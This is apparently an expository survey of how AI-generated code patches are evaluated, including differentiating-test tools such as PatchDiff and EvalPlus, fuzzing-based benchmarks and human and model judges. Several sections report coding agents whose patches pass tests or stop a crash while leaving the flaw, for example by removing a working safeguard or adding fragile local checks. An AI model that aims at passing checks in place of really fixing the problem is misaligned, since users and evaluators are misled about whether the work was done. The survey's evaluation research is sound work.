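Some of the 33 rejected submissions may be correct. An AI agent decides which promise each adversarial patch breaks, and no step checks that decision by running code. The gold patch is also the only correct implementation that has to pass the probes, so a probe could require an incidental feature of the gold patch and still meet every condition. The researchers try to prevent this by listing in the task description every behaviour the probes check. Running the probes on several different correct patches, as *SWEPatchTest* does with its generated tests, would show how well that works.

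## Generating tests that separate the two patches

An evaluator who has a gold patch can search for an input on which the gold and generated versions of the project behave differently, instead of relying on existing tests. Such an input yields a differentiating test, which passes under one patch and fails under the other.

The gold version also supplies the expected result. For a 12-kilogram express parcel, the correct delivery function from the previous example returns 18 and the faulty one returns 27, so the evaluator can write the assertion `== 18` without working out the price by hand. Every express parcel exposes that fault, so a few random inputs would reveal it, but other faults affect very few inputs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs ever behave differently, so a search that finds no difference doesn't prove that the patches are equivalent.

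### DiffTGen and the changed lines

*Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation* (Xin and Reiss, 2017) introduced DiffTGen, an early tool of this kind that checks patches from Java repair systems. One of its examples is the method `toBoolean`, which should return true for "yes" and false for most other text, but crashed on "tru". A repair system stopped the crash by changing one condition, but the patched method then returned true for any three-character string ending in "es". Even among three-character strings of ordinary keyboard characters, only about one in 2,300 exposes this mistake, and a generator must also find the right length.

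DiffTGen narrows the search by inserting a marker into the patched program that the program reaches only if the faulty and patched versions would take different branches. EvoSuite, a Java test generator that evolves inputs towards a goal, then looks for inputs that reach the marker. DiffTGen runs both versions on those inputs and compares the results. In the example, it found "@es", for which the faulty version returned false and the patched version returned true. DiffTGen then ran the human-fixed program, which returned false, and turned that result into an assertion. The process took 3.8 minutes.

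DiffTGen compares the outputs of the patched and faulty programs, and uses the human fix only to determine which is correct when they differ. It therefore misses any input on which both programs give the same wrong output. Comparing the patched program directly with the gold version avoids this problem.

Xin and Reiss tested DiffTGen on 89 patches from four repair systems. Ten were plainly equivalent to the human fix, and the researchers treated the other 79 as probably wrong. The tool reached the changed code in 72 of the 89 and found a difference in behaviour in 61. It generated tests that exposed errors in 39 of the 79 suspect patches (49.4%), taking about seven minutes per patch on average. Thirty one-minute searches exposed errors in 39 patches, while a single half-hour search did so in only 27, probably because a search that starts in the wrong place rarely finds its way out. The patches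 were easy to test in one respect, since each changed only one statement.

The researchers also added the new tests to the repair systems' test suites and ran the systems again. For 36 of the 39 bugs, the systems stopped producing wrong patches, usually because they produced no patch. For one bug, a system then found correct patches.

### EvalPlus and the reference solution

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to code written by language models. Its tool, EvalPlus, extends HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks that each come with a reference solution. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and writes initial inputs meant to cover difficult cases. EvalPlus then makes many small changes to those inputs according to their type. It raises or lowers a number by 1, removes or repeats a list item, and changes parts of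 a string. It runs the reference solution and the generated code on every input and compares the outputs.

One task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's solution sorted them but then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't keep its items in order. With the original test inputs, the items happened to come out sorted. When EvalPlus used `[6, 8, 1]` for both lists, the items came out in the wrong order.

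EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. The largest drop in pass rate among the 26 models was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Most of the new tests were redundant. A reduced set averaging 16.1 tests per task was almost as effective, because the researchers chose tests that together covered the same branches, killed the same mutants and caught the same wrong solutions as the full set.

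Some generated inputs are invalid. If a task concerns positive numbers, a difference between the two programs on −3 would be a false alarm. Liu, Xia and colleagues therefore wrote each task's conditions as assertions, such as `assert n > 0`, and discarded inputs that violated them. Wu and colleagues likewise regard a difference as the strongest evidence when the input meets the task's conditions and the requirement determines the right answer.

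Models often write test inputs that violate a task's stated constraints. In *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that 40.10% of the inputs a model wrote directly from those constraints were invalid. Having the model write a small input-generating program instead produced more valid inputs. Their tool, TrickCatcher, also works without a reference solution. It prompts a model for corrected variants of the program and takes the most common output that disagrees with the original program's as the expected result. The variants act as a pseudo-oracle but are far from independent, and the tool's best F1 score, which combines the share of bugs it finds with the share of its alarms that are real, was 51.34%. A trusted reference solution removes most of the doubt about the expected output.

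### How PatchDiff works

A HumanEval function takes simple values and returns one. A test in a project such as Django may have to set up a database and create several objects before it can call the changed code. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to generate differentiating tests for such projects, and it uses the developers' own tests as a guide to the set-up. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Compare the two patches without their comments, and stop if they are identical.
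2. Run all the project's test files under each patch, and record every chain of function calls that leads from a test to a function that one of the patches changed.
3. Take the first function outside the test files in each chain as a possible target. Keep at most ten targets, choosing those with the shortest chains.
4. For each target, collect the source files that contain the functions in its chains, as they stood before either patch, and delete the unrelated functions from them. Mark the places where existing tests call the target.
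5. Give a language model the target, both patches, the collected code and the shortest chain under each patch. Ask it to work out how the patches differ and then write a test file that passes under one patch and fails under the other. Request ten answers for each target.
6. If a test file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, show the model the results with the gold patch and ask for a repair. Allow two rounds of repair.
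7. Discard any test that enters the project through a function other than a target. Run the remaining tests 20 times under each patch, and keep a test if it passes all 20 runs under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

PatchDiff used GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model from 2024. With ten answers for each of ten targets, it can produce 100 test files for one generated patch before any repairs.

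Choosing functions that developers already test directly makes the differences more likely to matter, because developers usually have definite expectations of those functions. A difference in an internal helper function might never affect a user. PatchDiff can check results that the developers' tests ignore, but if none of those tests run the changed code, it has no call chain from which to choose a target function.

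The repair step makes the tests match the gold patch's behavior. If the model expected 20 and the gold version returns 18, the model changes the assertion to 18, so a mistake in the gold patch would become the expected result. PatchDiff also accepts tests that pass under the generated patch and fail under the gold one, which can happen if the model wrote its assertion to fit the generated patch. Such a test still reveals a difference, but it is not a newly failed test under this comparison's definition.

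The final filter removes fewer flaky tests than one might expect from 40 runs. A test survives if it passes all 20 runs under one patch and fails at least once under the other. If a test fails on 5% of runs under either patch, the probability of this is 2 × 0.95^20 × (1 − 0.95^20), or about 46%. The test must first have appeared to separate the patches, which it would do in about 9.5% of paired runs, so around 4% of such tests would get through both stages. Wang and colleagues don't report how many generated tests were flaky. Requiring a test to fail on nearly every run under the second patch would remove almost all flaky tests, but it would also discard tests that expose intermittent bugs.

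### The SymPy imaginary-coordinate task

SymPy, the algebra library, has a `Point2D` class that raises an error if a coordinate is imaginary. In the task sympy-22714, a user had switched off SymPy's automatic evaluation of expressions and found that even the point (1, 2) caused this error.

SymPy called `im(a)` to get each coordinate's imaginary part and rejected the coordinate if the result was anything other than zero. With evaluation off, `im(1)` stays an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true even though its value is zero, so the check rejected real numbers.

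The gold patch changed the condition to `im(a).is_zero is False`, which is true only when SymPy can determine that the imaginary part is not zero. CodeStory's patch put the whole check inside `if evaluate:`, so it no longer ran when evaluation was off. Both patches made the user's example work and passed SWE-bench's tests.

PatchDiff generated a test that creates `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit, and expects an error.

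| Point and setting | Base version | Gold patch | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), evaluation off | Error | Creates the point | Creates the point |
| (*I*, 1), evaluation on | Error | Error | Error |
| (*I*, 1), evaluation off | Error | Error | Creates the point |

The two patches behave differently only in the third row. The base version already handled that case correctly, so CodeStory's patch fixed the reported problem by removing a safeguard that worked. This would not be obvious from reading the two changes, because a reviewer would first have to find out what `im` returns when evaluation is off. The test shows the problem in one line, and an evaluator can reuse it on other patches for the same task.

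### How many patches PatchDiff separated

Wang and colleagues ran PatchDiff on the 877 accepted patches that they had also tested with the full developer suites.

| Tool | Accepted patches | Different from the gold patch | Of these, missed by the full suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 91 (29.3%) | 74 |
| Learn-by-Interact | 301 | 97 (32.2%) | 81 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 72 (27.2%) | 60 |
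| Total | 877 | 260 (29.6%) | 215 |

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 patches, 215 of which had passed every developer test that the researchers counted. A difference is not necessarily an error, so 29.6% is not the share of wrong patches.

Comparing the two methods also gives a rough idea of how many differences PatchDiff misses. Of the 68 patches the full developer suites caught, PatchDiff separated 45 from the gold patch and missed the other 23. If it finds the same two-thirds of all differing patches, about 390 of the 877 (45%) differ from the gold patch. That estimate would be too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious differences, and too high if many of the 260 patches PatchDiff separated were flagged because of flaky tests.

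### Why two general test generators found nothing

Wang and colleagues also compared PatchDiff with two existing test generators for Python. Pynguin searches for test inputs, and CoverUp generates tests with a language model and uses coverage measurements to improve them. Both need Python 3.10 or later, which only 14.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified support, so the comparison covered 133 of the accepted patches.

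| Tool | Patches for which it produced tests | Patches it separated from the gold patch |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | 117 | 56 |
| CoverUp | 40 | 0 |
| Pynguin | 3 | 0 |

PatchDiff skipped 15 patches that were identical to their gold patches and one that a parsing library couldn't read. It produced tests for all the other patches and separated 48% of them from their gold patches.

Most of the gap arose because software didn't run. Pynguin stopped with the same internal error on 93 patches, apparently because of a bug in Pynguin. CoverUp works only with the pytest test runner, while projects such as Django use their own. To include those projects, the researchers gave CoverUp none of the existing tests, so it had no examples of how to set up a database or other parts of the environment.

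The 40 patches for which CoverUp wrote tests allow a fairer comparison. Those tests found no differences, whereas PatchDiff, at its overall success rate, would have found differences in about 19 of the 40. CoverUp generated its tests from the gold version alone, to run as much of the code as possible, while PatchDiff gave its model both patches and told it to write tests that separate them. The 40 patches may not have been typical of the 133, but the result fits the earlier evidence that running a line is much easier than checking what it does.

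An evaluator who wants one test suite for all future patches can't tailor every test to a particular generated patch. *SWE-ABS* (2026) instructs a model to write new tests from the gold patch without tying the assertions to that patch's implementation.

### Kinds of difference

Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 to find out why the patches behaved differently. They split each patch into changes that each alter one behaviour, such as handling an empty list, and matched changes to the same behaviour across the two patches. One researcher did the labelling and consulted a second on doubtful cases.

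| Kind of difference | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behaviour in different ways | 36 | 46.8% |
| The generated patch makes an extra change | 21 | 27.3% |
| The two patches have no change in common | 16 | 20.8% |
| The generated patch lacks a change | 4 | 5.2% |

A SymPy task about converting expressions to Python code illustrates the first kind. A one-item tuple in Python needs a trailing comma, as in `(1,)`, and SymPy was leaving it out. Learn-by-Interact's patch added a comma only where the tuple needed one. The gold patch added one to every tuple, so an empty tuple became `(,)`, which is not valid Python. The generated patch looks better here, but it would fail a test whose expected value comes from the gold patch.

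Of the 21 patches with extra changes, 13 handled additional situations, such as special inputs, and 8 altered the program's logic in some other way. In the third kind, the gold and generated patches made their changes in different places. For one Django task, the gold patch changed the condition for reporting an error, while the generated patch changed what kind of object triggered it. In an example of a missing change, a generated patch for Matplotlib, a plotting library, stopped an unwanted warning about empty data in one function but not in a second one that the gold patch also corrected.

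Extra changes were about five times as common as missing ones, but agents may leave work unfinished more often than in this sample, which includes only patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. A patch that lacks an important change is likely to fail a fail-to-pass test and be excluded, whereas an extra change causes a failure only if an existing test checks the affected behaviour.

### Comparing program state in AutoPatchBench

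Engineers often find security flaws in C and C++ programs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs until one crashes it. That input can then be used as a test, and the fuzzer can produce many more. In April 2025, Meta released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 flaws found this way in real projects, each with the developers' fix.

AutoPatchBench grades a generated patch in three stages. The patched program must first build and no longer crash on the original input. It must then survive ten minutes of further fuzzing. Finally, the benchmark runs the generated and gold versions on inputs from the fuzzer and uses a debugger to compare their internal state.

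The two patches may change different functions, so the benchmark has to compare them at a common place. It records the chains of calls that lead to each changed function and finds where the chains meet. In the function above that point, it compares the arguments, return values and local variables after the patched function has returned. This can reveal a wrong value before it appears in any output.

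Some values vary for reasons unrelated to the patch, so AutoPatchBench runs each input three times and ignores anything that changes between runs. It also ignores fields whose names contain "build" or "time", since build identifiers had caused false alarms. If both versions time out, it treats them as equivalent. In some tasks the original crash input never reaches the code that the gold patch changed, so there is nothing to compare for that input.

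Meta tested several models with a simple patch generator on 113 of the easier tasks. The models produced patches that built and stopped the original crash on about 60% of tasks, but patches passed every stage on only 5% to 11% of all tasks. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two rates were 61.1% and 5.3%.

Security experts then reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing.

| Experts' judgement | Passed the state comparison | Failed the state comparison |
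|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 7 | 32 |

The comparison rejected 32 of the 39 incorrect patches and none of the five correct ones. However, seven of the 12 patches it accepted were wrong. Its acceptance of all five correct patches is weak evidence that it rarely rejects correct code, because a method that wrongly rejected 45% of correct patches would still have a 5% chance of accepting all five.

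Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, criticise comparing internal state because two programs can produce the same output from different intermediate values. Their benchmark instead compares the whole program's output. They also start part of their fuzzing from the original crash input and follow its path through the program before branching off. This method found a median of 33 further crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing.

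### Patches that stop the crash but leave the flaw

A bug in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, shows why checking for a crash isn't enough. When a Ruby call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. Because of a wrong number in one condition, the compiler left the arguments unpacked in some calls with exactly 15. The part of mruby that runs the compiled code then treated an ordinary value as the address of the missing array and read memory outside the permitted area.

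The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the first argument was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still did not pack the arguments into an array. If the first of the 15 was itself an array, the program passed the agent's check, treated that array as the full list of arguments and silently computed a wrong answer. Similar calls elsewhere in mruby could still cause the original memory error.

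Shen and colleagues built PatchBench from 213 tasks in which the necessary fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the projects and rewrote the surrounding code so that an agent couldn't just reproduce a memorized fix. They also reviewed the developers' fixes, discarded those that missed the cause, and removed unrelated changes from the rest.

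A generated patch must prevent the crash on every known crashing input. On harmless inputs, it must give the same output as the reference version and cause no new memory errors. It must also pass the project's working tests.

| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops all related crashes | Preserves other behaviour | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
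| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. The gap between the first and last columns is probably larger than for typical flaws, because the researchers chose tasks in which a repair at the crash site was unlikely to work.

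Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed another check. In 41 of them, it added a local safeguard that covered only some of the ways to trigger the flaw. Some patches from other agents failed because they deleted a whole feature to avoid the crash or rejected valid inputs along with the dangerous one.

Comparing outputs caught errors that the other checks missed. Without that comparison, the average share of solved tasks would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. The researchers reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and judged them all wrong.

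The tests developers write for a fix can expose some of the same problems. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP's `range` function, which crashed when one argument was a number and the other an empty array. One patch stops the crash by rejecting any mixture of a number and another type. The developers' patch still accepts a number with numeric text, as in `range(9.9, '0')`. Both patches pass the tests that existed before the fix, and only the test the developers added with the fix separates them.

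Le and colleagues measured this gap on 112 bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the existing tests | Passes the developers' tests after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests. Some of those patches may have been reasonable alternatives that the tests were too narrow to accept.

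Showing an agent the input that triggers a crash can widen the gap between how often it stops the crash and how often it passes the developers' tests. For the Go projects, Claude Sonnet 4.0 stopped 69.4% of the crashes without seeing the triggering code and 95.2% after seeing it, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Visible unit tests similarly make an agent much better at passing those tests.

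In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found similar behaviour on six complex flaws that developers disclosed between March and May 2026. They used the developers' fixes as a baseline and had AI models grade the patches. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 seldom blocked every known attack route without changing other behaviour. They often protected only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but didn't fix the cause.

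More fuzzing and more tests reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes crash replay, developer tests and fuzzing as complete but not sound, which in Barr and colleagues' terms means that they accept all correct patches and some incorrect ones. A developer's test can reject a correct patch if it demands an incidental detail, but PatchBench supports the claim that some incorrect patches are accepted. Shen and colleagues reviewed patches that had passed all their checks and found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of those by Atlantis, a specialised repair system, left the cause partly unfixed.

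*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) searches for such gaps by having a second agent attack each patched program. In 41% of runs on 101 known flaws, that agent found another way to exploit the same flaw after the patch had blocked the first. Official fixes can also be incomplete, and comparing a generated patch with the gold patch won't reveal an attack that works on both.

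## Deciding whether a difference in behaviour is an error

After a test finds a difference in behaviour between a generated patch and the gold patch, someone still has to decide whether the generated patch is wrong. Some evaluations skip that decision. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a study of whether language models can prove their fixes correct, audits Claude Opus 4.8's patches by searching for inputs on which they behave differently from the gold patches. A patch passes only if the audit finds no such input, so a correct patch can fail over a difference that doesn't matter.

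### Differences that are not faults

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) reports several harmless differences found by running generated tests on patches for Java programs. One test gave a mathematical routine an invalid input. The routine stops when the absolute value of a function is no greater than an accuracy setting, but the test set the accuracy to about −1,397, so this condition could never be met. A programmer would guess that the setting must be positive, but the test generator had no means of excluding negative values.

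In another case, the gold patch contained a change that the fix did not need. The program computes the logarithm of a factorial, and the human developer had added a table of precalculated values for small numbers. For *n* = 10, the gold version returned 15.104412573075516 and the generated version returned 15.104412573075518. The test required exact equality, so a difference in the seventeenth digit made the generated version fail. Generated tests easily come to depend on such details. A manual inspection for *SWE-ABS* found that the new tests for 53 of 500 tasks enforced behaviour specific to the gold patch, and the researchers corrected those tests.

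The human-written gold patch can also be worse than the generated patch. For one bug, the gold patch silently ignored an invalid number, while the generated patch raised an error. The generated patch therefore fails a test based on the gold patch.

Sometimes neither patch is clearly wrong, because no stated requirement covers the case. The task matplotlib-25311 concerns pickling, Python's way of saving an object so that a program can load it later. Saving certain figures failed because one of their parts held a reference to the canvas, the object that draws the figure on the screen, and Python can't pickle a canvas. CodeStory's patch replaces the reference with an empty value before saving and leaves it empty after loading, which is a common solution. The gold patch looks up the canvas whenever the program needs it, so the canvas remains accessible after loading. Both patches let the user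 save the figure, but the issue does not mention whether the canvas should be accessible afterwards, so Wang and colleagues could not decide whether CodeStory's patch was correct.

### The manual review of 77 differing patches

That patch was one of the 77 that Wang and colleagues sampled from the 260 differing patches. The researcher who had sorted the differences by kind also judged whether each patch was correct, using the issue, the results of the developers' tests and the differentiating tests. The researcher again consulted a colleague on doubtful cases. A patch counted as correct if it met the issue's requirements without introducing errors.

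| Judgement | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Undecidable from the issue and repository | 51 | 66.2% |

In two of the four correct cases, the difference came from a change in the gold patch unrelated to the issue. In the other two, the test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour.

The 22 incorrect patches fall into four kinds.

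| Kind | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves the issue but breaks something else | 11 | CodeStory's `Point2D` patch, which removed the check for imaginary coordinates |
| Fixes only part of the issue | 6 | A scikit-learn patch that should let a clustering method accept fractions for one setting, but still raises an error for some of them |
| Resolves the issue but adds an unrelated change | 3 | A Django patch that also repeats a line of code, which puts duplicate items in a list |
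| Contains a plain coding mistake | 2 | A SymPy patch that tries to catch an error type it has not defined |

Half of the 22 had passed every developer test that the researchers counted. SWE-bench's tests had missed even the plain coding mistakes, because they never ran the faulty branches.

Wang and colleagues advise reviewers to pay close attention to extra changes, to which they attribute 8 of the 22 errors. The sample modestly supports this advice. Of the 21 patches whose difference came from an extra change, 8 were incorrect (38%), compared with 14 of the other 56 (25%). With so few patches, the gap could be due to chance.

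### From 77 patches to 877

Wang and colleagues estimated how many of the 877 accepted patches are incorrect by assuming that the sample was typical of the 260. About 74 of the 260 would be incorrect at the sample's rate of 22 in 77. The developers' full test suites had caught another 23 that PatchDiff missed, which brings the total to about 97 of 877, or 11%.

This calculation treats all 51 undecided patches as correct. Other assumptions give very different results.

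| Assumption about the 51 undecided patches | Incorrect among the 260 | With the 23 others | Share of 877 | Drop in resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 74 | 97 | 11% | 6.5 points |
| Half incorrect | 160 | 183 | 21% | 12.2 points |
| All incorrect | 246 | 269 | 31% | 18.0 points |

The last column is the number of incorrect patches divided by 1,500, since three tools each attempted 500 tasks. The paper's main text gives the drop as 6.4 points, which differs from 6.5 only because of rounding. Its abstract gives 6.2 points, which rounding does not explain.

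Sampling error matters less than the undecided cases. Wang and colleagues give a margin of error of 9.4 percentage points for a sample of this size. If every undecided patch is correct, that would put the share of incorrect patches between about 8% and 14%.

Taking the full developer suite into account also changes the estimate slightly. In the sample, all 11 patches that failed the suite were incorrect, compared with 11 of the 66 that passed. At the latter rate, about 36 of the 215 patches that passed the suite would be incorrect. Adding all 68 patches that failed it gives 104, or 12% of 877.

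Every version of the estimate assumes that the 594 patches flagged by neither method are correct. The researchers sampled only from differing patches, so they have no data on this group. PatchDiff missed a third of the patches that the developer suites caught, so some of the 594 are probably incorrect too. If 5% of them were, the estimate would rise by 3.4 percentage points, so even the 31% is not a strict upper limit.

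### Random testing with ground truth

Ye and colleagues worked with patches that other researchers had already labelled, so they could check the tests and the labels against each other. They collected 638 patches from 14 repair systems for bugs in Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs with their human fixes. All the patches passed the developers' tests. The researchers behind the repair systems had labelled 257 correct and 381 incorrect.

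Ye and colleagues used random testing with ground truth, which generates tests from the gold version alone. Two tools, EvoSuite and Randoop, call this version with many different inputs and record its behaviour as assertions. The researchers ran each tool 30 times per bug and discarded any test that failed in three runs with the gold patch. They then ran the remaining 4.5 million tests on the generated patches and treated any failure as evidence of an error.

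The tests detected 274 of the 381 patches labelled incorrect (72%). DiffTGen detected 143, partly because it compares only values, whereas the new tests also detect when only one version crashes.

Among the 257 patches labelled correct, 16 failed at least one test. Ye and colleagues examined all 16 and concluded that ten of the labels were wrong, and the researchers who had assigned those ten labels agreed. Two of the mislabelled patches were for a bug whose fix was a single statement inside an `if` block. The repair system had put the right statement one or two lines too early, outside the block. The program ran out of memory on ten generated inputs, although the misplaced statement looks harmless when reading the code.

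The other six were false alarms:

| Cause | Patches |
|---|---|
| The two versions raised the same error from different functions | 2 |
| The gold patch handled an invalid value poorly or returned before reaching it | 2 |
| The input broke an unstated condition | 1 |
| The gold patch included an unrelated optimisation | 1 |

Ye and colleagues divide the six correct patches that the tests rejected by all 257 patches and report a false positive rate of 2.3%. But 160 of the 257 were identical to the gold patch apart from formatting and comments, so they had no real chance of failing. Of the other 97, ten had wrong labels, and a manual check found two more incorrect patches that the tests had missed. The remaining 85 were correct but written differently from the gold patch, and the tests rejected six of them, or 7.1%.

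How much to trust an alarm also depends on how good the patches are. If the 381 labels are right, the tests raised 290 alarms across the whole collection and six were false (2%). Among patches that researchers had already accepted as correct, six of 16 alarms were false (38%). As agents produce fewer wrong patches, a larger share of the differences that tests find will be harmless, even if the tests don't change.

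Ye and colleagues reached a verdict on all 16 patches, while Wang and colleagues left two-thirds of theirs undecided. The Java bugs probably had clearer expected behaviour than many GitHub issues. Ye and colleagues also classified alarms only as true or false, with no category for undecided cases.

### How often human judges agree

Three of the repair systems in Ye and colleagues' collection generated the same patch for a bug in a charting library. The researchers behind the first system labelled it correct, those behind the second labelled it incorrect, and those behind the third labelled it unknown. Independent developers in a separate study judged it incorrect. When Ye and colleagues discussed it with the second and third groups, they all agreed that it was correct.

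In the separate study, *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), Le, Bao and colleagues recruited 35 professional developers and had five of them judge each of 189 patches. The developers saw the generated patch, the gold patch, the source code and the failing tests. When asked whether the two patches were equivalent in meaning, they could answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know".

| Level of agreement | Patches | Judged incorrect | Judged correct |
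|---|---|---|---|
| All five gave the same verdict | 118 (62.4%) | 95 | 23 |
| All agreed, ignoring "I don't know" | 155 (82.0%) | 132 | 23 |
| A majority agreed | 187 (98.9%) | 152 | 35 |

Judges disagreed more often about patches that the majority accepted. At least one judge called the patch incorrect in 12 of the 35 cases with a majority for "correct" (34%), while at least one called it correct in about 20 of the 152 cases with a majority for "incorrect" (13%). This is plausible, since a judge needs only one bad input to reject a patch but has to rule out all of them to accept it.

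Some of the disagreement among developers came from mistakes. Le, Bao and colleagues asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority to look at the patch again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five changed their answer to match the majority. One of the three who kept their answer pointed to a small difference that others might consider unimportant, so that disagreement was about standards.

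The labels that researchers gave to patches from their own and competing systems matched the developers' majority verdict in 89% of cases. In ten of the twelve direct conflicts, the researchers accepted a patch that the developers rejected.

Agreement was higher in a second study, *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), in which three students judged each of 174 patches and all three agreed on 153 (87.9%). However, three judges have fewer chances to disagree than five, and researchers had already labelled all the patches correct.

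Neither study shows how well people can judge whether a patch resolves an issue. Le, Bao and colleagues asked developers whether patches were equivalent to the gold patch, so a developer who followed the instructions would have rejected a valid alternative that behaved differently. These developers had not worked on the projects either, so they could agree with one another and still not know what the original developers wanted.

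### Language models as judges

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used two small language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, to compare patches without running them. Each model read the issue, the gold patch and a generated patch that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, then listed every functional difference, such as a different return value or error. The instructions were to ignore style, comments and the wording of messages unless the issue specified it.

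Haiku found at least one difference in 66% of the patches and GPT-5 mini in 62%. Both found one in 57%, so neither did in 29%, and the models agreed on 86% of patches overall. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. If the two models had flagged patches independently at those rates, they would have agreed on about 54%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

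For the two models, κ = (0.86 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.70. Le, Bao and colleagues report an average of 0.69 between pairs of human judges. The models' task was easier, though, because they counted as agreeing if both found a difference, even if they found different ones. They agreed less about what kind of difference a patch contained, such as whether it affected ordinary inputs or only unusual ones.

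The 57% may include differences that are not errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues instructed the models comparing the patches to treat the gold patch as correct even if they disagreed with it, and they point out that a difference may reflect a choice that the issue left open. The figure is about twice the 29.6% that PatchDiff found, but the two studies covered different agents. PatchDiff also had to produce a test that demonstrated each difference, while a model reading the code can miss differences or report ones that don't exist. In the newer study, patches from more recent models differed more from the gold patch, which could mean more errors or just more independence from the human solution.

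A language model can also judge directly whether two patches are equivalent. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did this by examining the repository, both patches and the official tests. Its verdicts matched the results of running the tests 93.0% of the time. This score measures how well the model predicts test results, so correctly rejecting a bad patch that the tests accept would count as a mistake.

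Models can also judge the same behaviour inconsistently. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a Django task about the default permissions for uploaded files. Twelve of 14 systems made the same effective change to the setting as the gold patch, but the model grading them against a list of criteria gave them different verdicts.

### A decision procedure with an "undecided" label

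An evaluator can combine these lessons in a procedure that examines each difference separately:

1. Run the test equally often with both patches, and set it aside if the difference does not hold up.
2. Check whether the program is supposed to accept the input. If the input breaks a documented or obvious condition, such as a negative accuracy, ignore the difference.
3. Look for a requirement that covers the input in the issue, the documentation and the existing tests. If there is none, run the base version. Where the issue doesn't call for a change, the old behaviour is the best available guide.
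4. Compare both patches with the requirement. The difference is an error if the generated patch violates it, and is not an error if the generated patch meets it, whatever the gold patch does.
5. If no requirement settles the matter, label the difference undecided and write down the open question.

The third step settles the `Point2D` case, because the base version rejected imaginary coordinates with evaluation switched off and the issue gave no reason to change that. In matplotlib-25311, the base version could not save the figure at all, so there is no earlier behaviour after loading to compare with. The step therefore cannot settle whether the canvas should be accessible in a loaded figure.

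A patch is incorrect if any of its differences is an error. If none is an error but at least one is undecided, the patch is undecided. Otherwise the evaluator records that no error was found.

At least two people should judge each difference independently, since most of the dissenting developers who took a second look changed their minds. If a language model does the judging, the evaluator can include a reformatted copy of the gold patch as a control, because any functional difference the model reports in the copy is a false positive.

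Wu and colleagues recommend recording the input that exposed each difference, the requirement that decided it and any disagreement between reviewers. They also recommend reporting uncertain cases as a separate group. According to *Decided or Open?* (2026), however, program repair papers usually apply a convention to patches that nobody has reviewed, such as counting them all as incorrect, and then report a single number as if every label were known. An evaluator can instead calculate the range of results that the missing labels allow, which in Wang and colleagues' sample is 22 to 73 incorrect patches out of 77. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to answer the open questions, usually by asking the project's maintainers.

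## Official tests that reject correct code

A benchmark's harness counts every newly failed test against the generated patch, even if the test checks a detail that the issue left open. It therefore wrongly rejects a correct patch that handles that detail differently from the gold patch. A person comparing the two patches could leave the difference undecided.

### How tests come to require one particular fix

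Developers usually write the tests for a bug fix together with the fix. The tests only have to pass with that patch, so developers have little reason to check whether they would accept another correct fix. Developers also settle many details while discussing the pull request, after a user has written the issue. The gold patch and the tests reflect those decisions, but the agent sees only the issue.

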